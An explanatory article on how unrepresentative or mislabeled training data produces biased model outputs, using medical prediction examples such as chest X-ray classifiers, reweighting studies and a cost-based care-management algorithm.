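# How Biased or Unrepresentative Training Data Leads to Biased Model Outputs, in Medical Prediction and Search Clicks

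## How a model learns from examples, and what "bias" means

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rule from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to fall ill or die, and search engines use them to rank results. Faults in the examples can make a model work worse for some people than for others. The examples may include few people from some groups, or the recorded answers may reflect what somebody decided rather than what was true. Users may also apply the model to people unlike those it learned from, and its outputs may shape the data used to train the next model. People loosely call all of these problems "biased data" or "algorithmic bias", but fixing one often does nothing to fix another.

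### Learning from examples

The usual method is supervised learning. Each example in the training data pairs some inputs (a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, say) with a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, such as whether the patient had a heart attack within a year. Write xᵢ for the inputs of example i, yᵢ for its label, and f for a candidate model, so that f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction. A loss function L sets a penalty for each prediction. The simplest is zero for a right answer and one for a wrong answer; another common choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. Training is a search, among models of some chosen form, for the one with the smallest average loss over all n examples:

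minimise over f: (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Every example enters this sum with the same weight, 1/n. The formula has no term for whose record it is, how carefully anyone measured the label, or how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model must give everybody the same answer, and 70 labels are "well" and 30 are "ill". Under the zero-or-one loss, answering "well" makes 30 errors and answering "ill" makes 70, so training selects "well", the majority vote. Under the squared loss, with 1 for ill and 0 for well, a constant prediction c has an average penalty of 0.7c² + 0.3(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.3, the average of the labels. A more flexible model in effect takes the vote or average among patients with similar inputs, but each patient still counts once. Equal weights are the default, though developers can change them.

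The average covers only the training data, but a model is built to be used on new cases. The people whose records are in the training data are a sample from a source population, which is everyone whose record could have arrived by the same route, such as all patients of one hospital. The target population is the people the model will be used on, and it may differ from the source population. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) explains that training minimises the expected loss under the distribution of the training data, and that statisticians speak of selection bias when this differs from the true distribution. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may match Pittsburgh's driving habits faithfully and still be wrong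 for the United States as a whole. More data from Pittsburgh would make the sample more representative of that city, but not of the rest of the country.

### Measuring a model's errors

Average loss is a poor guide to how a medical model will behave on a ward, so researchers usually report other quantities. They can calculate three of these from one table. Suppose a model assigns one of three risk levels to each of 100 patients, and the hospital then waits to see who falls ill.

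| Predicted risk | Patients | Fell ill | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The true positive rate is the fraction of real cases that the model catches, and it depends on the risk threshold the hospital chooses. If doctors act on a predicted risk of 50% or more, they catch 16 of the 30 cases, or 53%. If they act on 20% or more, they catch 25, or 83%, but they also raise 25 false alarms among the 70 patients who stay well. Some papers instead report the false negative rate, the fraction of real cases missed, which is 47% at the 50% threshold.

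AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a cutoff score. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who fell ill a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed well, with a tie counting as half. The table yields 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The ill patient has the higher score in 1,461 of them and the lower score in 161, and the other 478 are ties, so the AUC is (1,461 + 239) / 2,100, or 0.81. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) also reports an AUC of 0.81, for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from clinical notes.

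Calibration means that predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurs. The table is perfectly calibrated: 16 of 20 is 80%, 9 of 30 is 30%, and 5 of 50 is 10%.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Halving every predicted risk, to 40%, 15% and 5%, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.81. But the predictions are no longer calibrated, and the true positive rate at the 50% line drops to zero. A model that predicts 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, so it can't help decide whom to treat first.

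A measure computed over all patients can also hide poor results for some of them, so studies of bias compute these measures separately for each group. The measures usually can't all be equal across groups. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that no model can be calibrated in every group and also have equal false negative and false positive rates across groups, unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in each group, so someone has to choose which measure matters for the decision.

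### Three meanings of "bias"

Danks and London define bias neutrally, as "deviation from a standard". Much of the confusion about the word comes from people having different standards in mind.

In statistics, bias is systematic error in an estimate. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. In law and in most research on fairness, bias means a difference between groups, either in how they are treated or in how often the model is wrong about them. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision treats someone less favourably because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a rule that appears neutral disadvantages one group more than others.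 In everyday speech, bias means prejudice, an attitude that a person holds.

Any of these can occur without the other two. A blood-pressure cuff that reads five points too low on every arm produces systematic error, but the error is the same for every group and nobody's attitude caused it.

A model can miss more cases in one group than another even when its predictions are correct on average and no prejudice went into them. Suppose the table above also included a second group of 100 patients, 30 of whom fall ill, but the disease presents differently in this group and the inputs don't indicate who has it. The model can do no better than predict 30% for each of these patients, which is perfectly calibrated. Because 30% is below the 50% threshold, the hospital catches none of the cases in this group, compared with 53% in the first.

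Prejudice may leave no trace in the data. A nurse who dislikes a group of patients but copies their temperatures from a digital thermometer still produces correct records. Researchers have to measure whether prejudice changes care, and Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, note that its impact "varies between studies". They designed their own experiment to measure attitude and treatment separately. Actors playing Black and White patients with uncontrolled cancer pain made unannounced visits to 96 physicians, and the researchers assessed the physicians' implicit racial bias separately from the visits.

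The standards can also conflict. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion. Results with 5% women would be statistically accurate, but one might still object to them. Danks and London describe how a developer might deliberately accept statistical bias to meet a moral standard, by training a model for allocating healthcare on data that do not match the present population so that it does not perpetuate an unjust state of affairs.

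### The unlimited-data test

Attempts to sort the sources of bias are older than the present wave of machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, with roots in social institutions, technical bias, which comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which arises in use. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, instead followed the steps of building a model and found seven places where harm can enter: history itself, the sampling of people, the measurement of inputs and labels, the pooling of unlike groups, the learning procedure, the evaluation and the deployment. (They call the people on whom a model is used the "use population", and keep "target population" for the group the data collectors set out to sample.)

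They acknowledge that their categories overlap. Asking whether the fault would disappear with unlimited data from the same source is cruder, but useful in many practical cases.

The idea comes from econometrics. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, who separated the errors that come from having a finite sample from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. Collecting more observations reduces the sampling errors, but overcoming the remaining limits, which economists call identification problems, requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

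Suresh and Guttag describe two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses them more often in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves because it had lacked such examples. Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the labels are ratings by people who marked women down, and the new records have the same wrong labels.

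If doctors diagnose 90 of every 100 ill men but only 60 of every 100 ill women, a million records will reproduce those proportions more exactly than a thousand would. Adding records also doesn't correct the error when a hospital algorithm predicts a patient's cost instead of illness, or when a search result gets clicks because it is high on the page.

Suresh and Guttag point out that purely random label error averages out with enough data, while error that differs between groups does not. This is true of numerical labels whose errors average zero, but not generally of yes-or-no labels. If clerks flip one label in ten at random, a true risk of 20% appears in the data as 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, however many records there are. These errors preserve the ranking of patients by risk but make the predicted risks miscalibrated.

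The other fault that unlimited data cannot fix is a source that some people can never enter. Records of an infectious disease, for example, may cover only patients whom somebody thought sick enough to test. The best measurement of how much error this can cause comes from surveys, where the "model" is the single average described earlier. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of US adults with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by mid-May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address and given tablets and internet access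 if they had no connection at home, was off by 4.2 points. The CDC's count is also imperfect, but even a 10% error in it could account for at most 10 of the 17 points.

The same paper breaks the error of such an average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who respond, and σ is the spread of the answers, about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person responds. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. A correlation of 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice in ordinary data, then gives an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 points. A random sample of ten people has a typical error of 0.5/√10, which is also 16 points. So, as the paper points out, 250,000 responses may be no more accurate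 than ten people picked at random. Only a survey that everyone answers would bring the error to zero, and a survey on Facebook cannot reach people who do not use it.

Bradley and colleagues could explain only part of the gap. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, and its organisers did not correct for education. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a second case, from India. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccine uptake by 37% on average, while a survey with 2,700 responses overstated it by 14%.

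Researchers can estimate how much of a model's error would remain with unlimited data by extrapolating from the data they have. Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset and fitted the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain. One model used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and extrapolation suggests that about 4 points of it would remain however many records were added. The gap in false positive rates would settle at about 8 points, the same as with the full dataset, so more records of the same kind would not reduce it. For a model predicting the ratings in book reviews, the gap between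 male and female authors might disappear with more reviews of the less represented gender. These results are extrapolations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that δ is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

Their work also complicates the test, because a gap that survives unlimited data can have causes other than wrong labels or missing people. The inputs may predict the outcome better in one group than in another, as in the example of the second hundred patients, and then the remedy is to measure something new about those patients. Or the chosen form of model may be too rigid to fit both groups.

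Chen and colleagues score predictions against the recorded labels and set aside errors in those labels. By that measure, the hiring model could appear to improve with more data, because it would agree more closely with the prejudiced raters. The test works only if error is measured against the facts, which requires a measurement of those facts from outside the training data. The CDC's count provided one for the vaccine surveys, but many medical datasets have nothing comparable.

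## When a group's share of the training data affects its results

People often blame a model's poor results for a group on the group's small share of the training data. A small share can do harm in two ways. If the model must use one rule for groups that need different rules, training fits that rule to the larger group. If the model can learn a separate rule for each group, it has only a few examples for learning the smaller group's rule. More data in the same proportions will make the smaller group's separate rule more accurate, but it won't improve a shared rule.

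### One rule for two groups

Suppose a blood marker is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 in each of two groups, A and B. People in group A have a disease if their reading is above 50, and people in group B have it if their reading is above 40. Group B makes up 10% of the training data. The model sees only the marker, so it must use one threshold t and predict disease for everyone above it.

For a threshold between 40 and 50, the model raises false alarms for members of A between t and 50, and misses members of B between 40 and t. The fraction of all people it gets wrong is

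error(t) = 0.9 × (50 − t)/100 + 0.1 × (t − 40)/100

Raising the threshold by one point removes errors for 0.9% of all people and adds errors for 0.1%, so the total error falls from 9% at t = 40 to 1% at t = 50. Above 50 the model starts to miss cases in both groups, so 50 is the best single threshold. At that threshold, all the remaining errors are in B. In B, 60% of people are ill and 10% have readings between 40 and 50, so the model misses one sixth of B's cases and none of A's.

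Adding a million records in the same proportions would leave the threshold at 50. A moderate increase in B's share would also leave it there, because under the zero-or-one loss the best threshold is the one that suits the larger group. Once B makes up more than half of the data, the best threshold drops to 40. The model then detects every case in B but raises false alarms for a fifth of the healthy people in A. If the model receives group membership as an input, it can use 50 for A and 40 for B, which removes the error entirely.

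Predicting a risk instead of a yes or no does not avoid the problem. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the relation for inputs x, outcome y and group a as

p(y | x) = sum over groups a of p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The predicted risk is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by the probability that a person with those inputs belongs to each group. At a reading of 45, the prediction is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%. This is perfectly calibrated across everyone with this reading, but the true risk is 0% in group A and 100% in group B.

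If the inputs reveal a person's group, the weight on that group approaches 1 and the averaging stops. Some kinds of image reveal the group more clearly than others. When Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise patients' groups, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse the general case of how B's share affects the best rule a model could learn from unlimited data if it sees the inputs but not the group. Adding members of B raises the predicted risk at given inputs only if members of B are more likely to be ill than members of A with the same inputs. If the two risks are equal, B's share makes no difference. If members of B are less likely to be ill, a small share exposes them to false alarms instead of missed cases.

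They use this to prove that unequal group sizes can cause a gap in true positive rates even when sample quality doesn't differ. The main condition is that, among people just below the decision line, B's members are more at risk than A's and account for more than their usual share of the cases. The gap then grows at least in proportion to α − 1/2, where α is A's share, as long as the constants describing the people near the line don't shrink towards zero. In the threshold example the gap appears all at once because everyone between 40 and 50 has the same predicted risk, whereas the line moves gradually when risks vary smoothly.

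### Too few examples

Suppose the model is now given each person's group and trained on 900 people from A and 100 from B. Neighbouring readings lie about 0.11 points apart in A and about 1 point apart in B. The data show only that each group's threshold lies between its highest healthy reading and its lowest ill one, so the range of possible thresholds is about nine times as wide for B as for A. The resulting error in the estimated threshold is random, unlike the error from a shared threshold, so a larger sample would reduce it.

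Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the numbers of examples:

error of group g ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce; σ sets its size and p sets how fast it shrinks. The second term, with τ and q, is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The last term, δ, means the same as in Chen and colleagues' curve, which had no separate term for other groups' data. In principle, σ, τ and δ can all differ between groups.

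If developers train a separate model for each group, other groups' data cannot help, so τ = 0. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model properly accounts for this, σ = 0 and only the total amount of training data matters. Rolf and colleagues also work out a case between these extremes, a linear model in which two groups share the same slopes but have different baselines. Both groups' data help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help to estimate its baseline, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g.

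In this example, a minority makes up 10% of both the population and a training set of 10,000 examples. With σ = 1, p = 1/2 and τ = δ = 0 for both groups, each group's error is 1/√n_g. The minority's error is 1/√1,000, or 3.16%. The majority has nine times as much data, so its error is one third as large, at 1/√9,000, or 1.05%.

One might expect that developers who care only about overall accuracy should sample people in proportion to the population. Under this formula they should not. At a 10% share, one more minority example reduces the minority's error 27 times as much as one more majority example reduces the majority's, since the benefit falls with n_g^(3/2) and 9^(3/2) = 27. The minority counts for only a ninth as much in the overall error, but that still leaves the minority example worth three times as much. The best share is where the two benefits are equal:

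0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)) ≈ 0.19

| Minority's share of 10,000 examples | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.16% | 1.05% | 1.26% |
| 19% | 2.29% | 1.11% | 1.23% |
| 50% | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |

Raising the minority's share to 19% barely lowers the overall error, but it cuts the minority's error by more than a quarter. Raising it further to 50% makes the groups equal but increases the overall error, because the minority is still only a tenth of the people on whom hospitals will use the model. The 19% figure also assumes that σ is the same in both groups. If the minority's cases are easier to learn, its best share is smaller and can even fall below 10%.

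Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and US census records. They held the size of the training set fixed and varied the mix of two groups. Overall error barely changed across the middle range of shares, even where each group's error changed considerably. Overall error rose sharply for the photographs when animals fell below 10% of the data, and for the skin lesions when patients aged 55 and over fell below 20%.

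An exponent of p = 1/2 seems optimistic for most data. The fitted p was close to 1/2 for the photographs (0.47 and 0.54), but for skin lesions it was 0.20 in the older patients and 0.13 in the younger ones. With p = 0.2, doubling a group's examples reduces the first term by only about 13%.

The formula is also hard to use for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used the fit to choose the mix for a new sample of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for a genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. Another result contradicts the assumption that adding data from other groups never worsens a group's results. The skin lesion images came from several studies, and the largest study contained only benign lesions. Removing its 7,401 images from a training set of 16,965 raised the AUC on the remaining studies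 from 0.890 to 0.905.

Their experiments also show that errors for groups with very small shares sometimes grew more steeply when the model had group membership as an input, probably because it then learned group-specific rules from a handful of examples. In the marker example, membership improved the results without this drawback because the disease followed the marker exactly. With noisy data and ten members of B, a slightly wrong shared threshold could be better than a separate one that is mostly a guess.

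### Experiments on chest X-rays

Groups that are both rare in the training data and badly served by the model are easy to find, but their rarity may not be the only cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in three public collections of chest X-rays, a model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in the training data. But older patients may also have more complicated X-rays. To measure the effect of a group's share, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

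In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise 14 chest diseases, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the X-rays were of women. The X-rays came from the NIH collection, which has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The researchers gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each disease, so that differences in how common a disease was could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, and checked the results with two other network designs and a second collection, CheXpert.

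Models trained on only one sex had a lower AUC for the other. Even with a 25%/75% split, the average AUC for the underrepresented sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data performed about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so replacing half of the men's images with women's did not detectably lower the AUC for men. These results are consistent with the explanation that much of what a model learns from one sex's images also applies to the other, and that each additional image from a group helps less.

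The effect varies in size. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) trained models to screen chest X-rays for COVID-19 on data with 11 different ratios of men to women. The ratio had slight effects in two of their three screening tasks. Training on a single age range had more consistent effects, but those were not large either.

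Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, examined whether balancing men and women in the training data would make a model work equally well for both. They used the same two collections, in which some patients had a single X-ray and others had more than a hundred. The researchers kept one image per patient so that a few heavily imaged patients couldn't dominate the training. For each disease, they trained separate models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten splits of the data.

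For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models tested on the NIH collection did better on men whatever the sex ratio of the training images, even when every image came from a woman. In CheXpert the pattern was reversed. The sex ratio did affect the results, strongly for some diseases, but equal shares of men and women often did not produce equal AUCs.

Breast tissue, which can obscure the lower lungs on an X-ray, was one suspected cause, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image. Anatomy also does not explain why the gap reverses between hospitals. When the researchers trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps between the sexes appeared only in tests on NIH images, wherever the training images came from. This suggests a problem with the NIH test cases, such as wrong labels or a different mix of patients,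 that changing each sex's share of the training data would not remove.

One candidate is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain in an X-ray therefore often means that the patient has already been diagnosed. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models do worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain, and on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If drains are more common among one sex's cases in a dataset, the model will seem better at diagnosing that sex. Adding more X-rays of the other sex would not necessarily stop the model from relying on the drains.

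### Why some groups are more sensitive than others

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, looked for a way to predict when share matters. They took models that had already trained on a random part of a dataset and fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training on new examples. For each attribute, such as sex or type of scanner, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points as the share goes from nothing to everything. (The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones.)

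The table gives some of their slopes. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, while last-layer fine-tuning adjusts only its final step.

| Data and task | Groups compared | Slope, full fine-tuning | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | Women and men | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | Side and frontal views | 0.034 | 0.001 |
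| Skin lesions, malignant or benign | Men and women | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions, malignant or benign | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.094 | 0.000 |

Random splits, where the true slope should be zero, gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008 under full fine-tuning, so the slope for sex in chest X-rays is no larger than noise. This does not contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, because the models had already been trained on images of both sexes before fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data included no women, and the task covered only one disease. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects on loss were up to about ten times as steep as in last-layer fine-tuning.

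None of three common explanations for the differences predicted the slopes across all the datasets. The explanations were that a group might benefit most from a larger share if it was scarce in the original training data, if the model started out doing badly on it, or if it had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. Some worked in a single dataset. In the online comments, for example, the groups with the worst initial accuracy gained the most, with a correlation of 0.93. In the skin lesion data, none of the three had a detectable relationship with the slopes, but that test had only ten groups and could easily have missed a moderate one.

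A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. To explain their results, Alloula and colleagues hypothesize that the more a pre-trained model's lists differ between two groups with the same label, the more the groups' shares of the training data matter. Suppose X-rays of ill men and ill women produce similar lists, and so do X-rays of healthy men and healthy women. Whatever the last layer learns from men then applies to women too. But frontal and side X-rays look very different, and signs of disease can appear in different places. If their lists also differ, a last layer trained only on frontal views learns little about side views.

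A simple test with handwritten digits illustrates this. Researchers coloured the digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, which requires recognising the digit but not its colour. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on their share of the training data. Accuracy on digits below five fell sharply when those digits became scarce, and the same was true of the higher digits. All these groups had the same original share, initial accuracy and proportion of odd digits, so the three common explanations could not account for the difference.

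They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the marker example, the distance is 1/5 among the healthy. Among the ill it is 1/6, because one sixth of B's cases have readings that none of A's cases have.

Their theorem concerns two models that use the same fixed representation and differ only in the group shares used to train the last layer. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then

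change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If the two groups' distributions are within ε of each other, each is also within ε of the combined distribution. Each model's accuracy on a group can then differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. The two models' accuracies on that group can therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

So the theorem guarantees that share matters little when the groups are close together, but it does not prove that share matters when they are far apart. In the marker example, ε = 1/5 allows a change of 40 points or more, but moving the threshold from 50 to 40 changes B's balanced accuracy by only about 8 points. For the skin lesions, even random splits had measured distances above 0.25, so the bound was above 50 points and ruled out almost nothing. The researchers also measured the distance for each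 number in the list separately and averaged the results. This average can be smaller than the distance between the complete lists, which the theorem uses, so a low measured value does not strictly guarantee that share matters little.

The theorem applies to last-layer fine-tuning because the rest of the network stays fixed. Full fine-tuning and training from scratch can change the representation, so the evidence for them is experimental. In those experiments, the measured separation between groups correlated with how much a group's share of the data affected its results. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the measure of distance. The pattern also appeared in two large models, each trained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing it by sex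 or race had little effect.

Alloula and colleagues also tried to change the separation directly, by penalising a model during its original training for placing groups of X-rays far apart. This reduced the measured distance by 13%, and the slope fell from 0.010 to about zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a model that has lost useful information may respond less to any change in its data. The experiment therefore supports a causal link but does not prove it.

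### Reweighting and rebalancing

Developers often can't collect more data, so they change how much the existing examples count. The usual method multiplies each example's loss by its group's desired share divided by that group's share of the training data. If a minority makes up 10% of the data and should count as half, each minority example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each majority example gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Developers can get a similar effect by showing the model minority examples more often or by discarding majority examples. They use the same formula to adapt a model to a different population.

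When one rule has to serve two groups, the groups' weights determine which group the errors fall on. In the marker example, giving each member of B more than nine times the weight of a member of A moves the threshold from 50 to 40. This eliminates missed cases in B, but the total error rises from 1% to 9% of all people, and all of the errors are now false alarms in A. That could be a good trade if missing the disease is deadly and a false alarm means one more blood test. However, reweighting only replaces one kind of error with another, whereas giving the model each person's group removes both.

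Weights do much less about a shortage of examples, because counting 100 people nine times doesn't provide the information of 900. They also make the estimate noisier. If one patient counts five times, that patient's peculiarities move the average five times as far, and the contribution to the variance is 25 times as large. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025) gives for weights w as

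effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For 10,000 examples with a 10% minority weighted up to half the total, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 27,778, so the effective sample size is 3,600. With a 1% minority, it would be only 396. In the 10% case, discarding majority examples until the groups are equal wastes even more data, leaving 2,000 examples. Weighting survey responses reduces the effective sample size in the same way. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that no weight can correct for a group with no members in the sample.

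Rolf and colleagues prove that a different mix of examples with different weights can estimate the same weighted loss with less variance, unless the weights already match how variable the losses are in each group. Where a group's weight is too high, the better design samples more of its members and gives each a smaller weight. Their experiments mostly agree with this. Weighting helped most when a group was almost absent, but it helped less than a well-chosen mix of data would have. Weighting made little difference for the course and census records and increased the error for the book reviews. On the two image datasets, a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst was more effective than weighting.

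Other results on rebalancing are mixed. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple balancing was among the best ways to reduce gaps between the sexes in chest X-ray diagnosis. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that balanced sampling does not necessarily make a model fairer than ordinary sampling. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of groups also matters, since correcting for some sets of groups gave worse results than no correction.

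Weights can even hurt the group that developers want to help. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied a popular scheme that weights people by group and outcome together, so that the outcome is equally common in every group of the weighted data. They simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions. In one, a minority made up 20% of the people, and 13.5% of its members had the outcome, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate was 10.7%, so the scheme gave each minority member with the outcome a weight of 10.7/13.5, or about 0.79, which made these cases count less in the group where they were more common.

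With logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from the minority's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that the method worked. When the minority instead had the lower rate of the outcome, the same scheme reduced its false negative rate by 11.2 points.

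The simulated labels were all correct, but real ones may not be. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. The recorded rate among these women may therefore be too low, and weights that raise their predicted risk could bring it closer to their true risk. Whether reweighting helps or harms them depends on how many of their cases doctors failed to record.

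## When a recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters

Changing the mix or weights of training examples doesn't help much when the label records the wrong thing. A hospital may want to know who will be ill next year, but its databases hold bills, diagnosis codes and test results. Developers choose one of these as the label and hope it tracks illness closely enough. Such a label is a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the outcome that matters.

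A proxy can be very different from the real outcome and still rank people correctly. If treating each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year, ranking patients by cost gives the same order as ranking them by number of illnesses. The harm comes when the gap between the proxy and the real outcome differs by group. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per illness on members of group A but only $1,600 on members of group B. If a programme admits everyone who costs at least $8,000 a year, members of B have to be sicker to get in, with five illnesses rather than four.

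Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, put this condition formally. Let s be the best possible prediction of the proxy, given a person's inputs and group. The proxy is biased if, for people with the same s,

average real outcome in group A ≠ average real outcome in group B

In the example, a score of $8,000 corresponds to four illnesses in group A and five in group B. The definition assumes the best possible prediction, which rules out scarce data or a badly fitted model as the explanation for this difference. They also suggest a simpler causal criterion for proxies that result from the real outcome, as medical bills result from illness: among people with the same real outcome, the proxy should not depend on group.

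### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

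The data covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and as no other race or ethnicity. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their primary-care doctors some background information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

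Researchers outside a company can rarely find out what its algorithm predicts, but this team had the inputs, the label and the scores. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

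Their costs, however, were nearly the same. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost.

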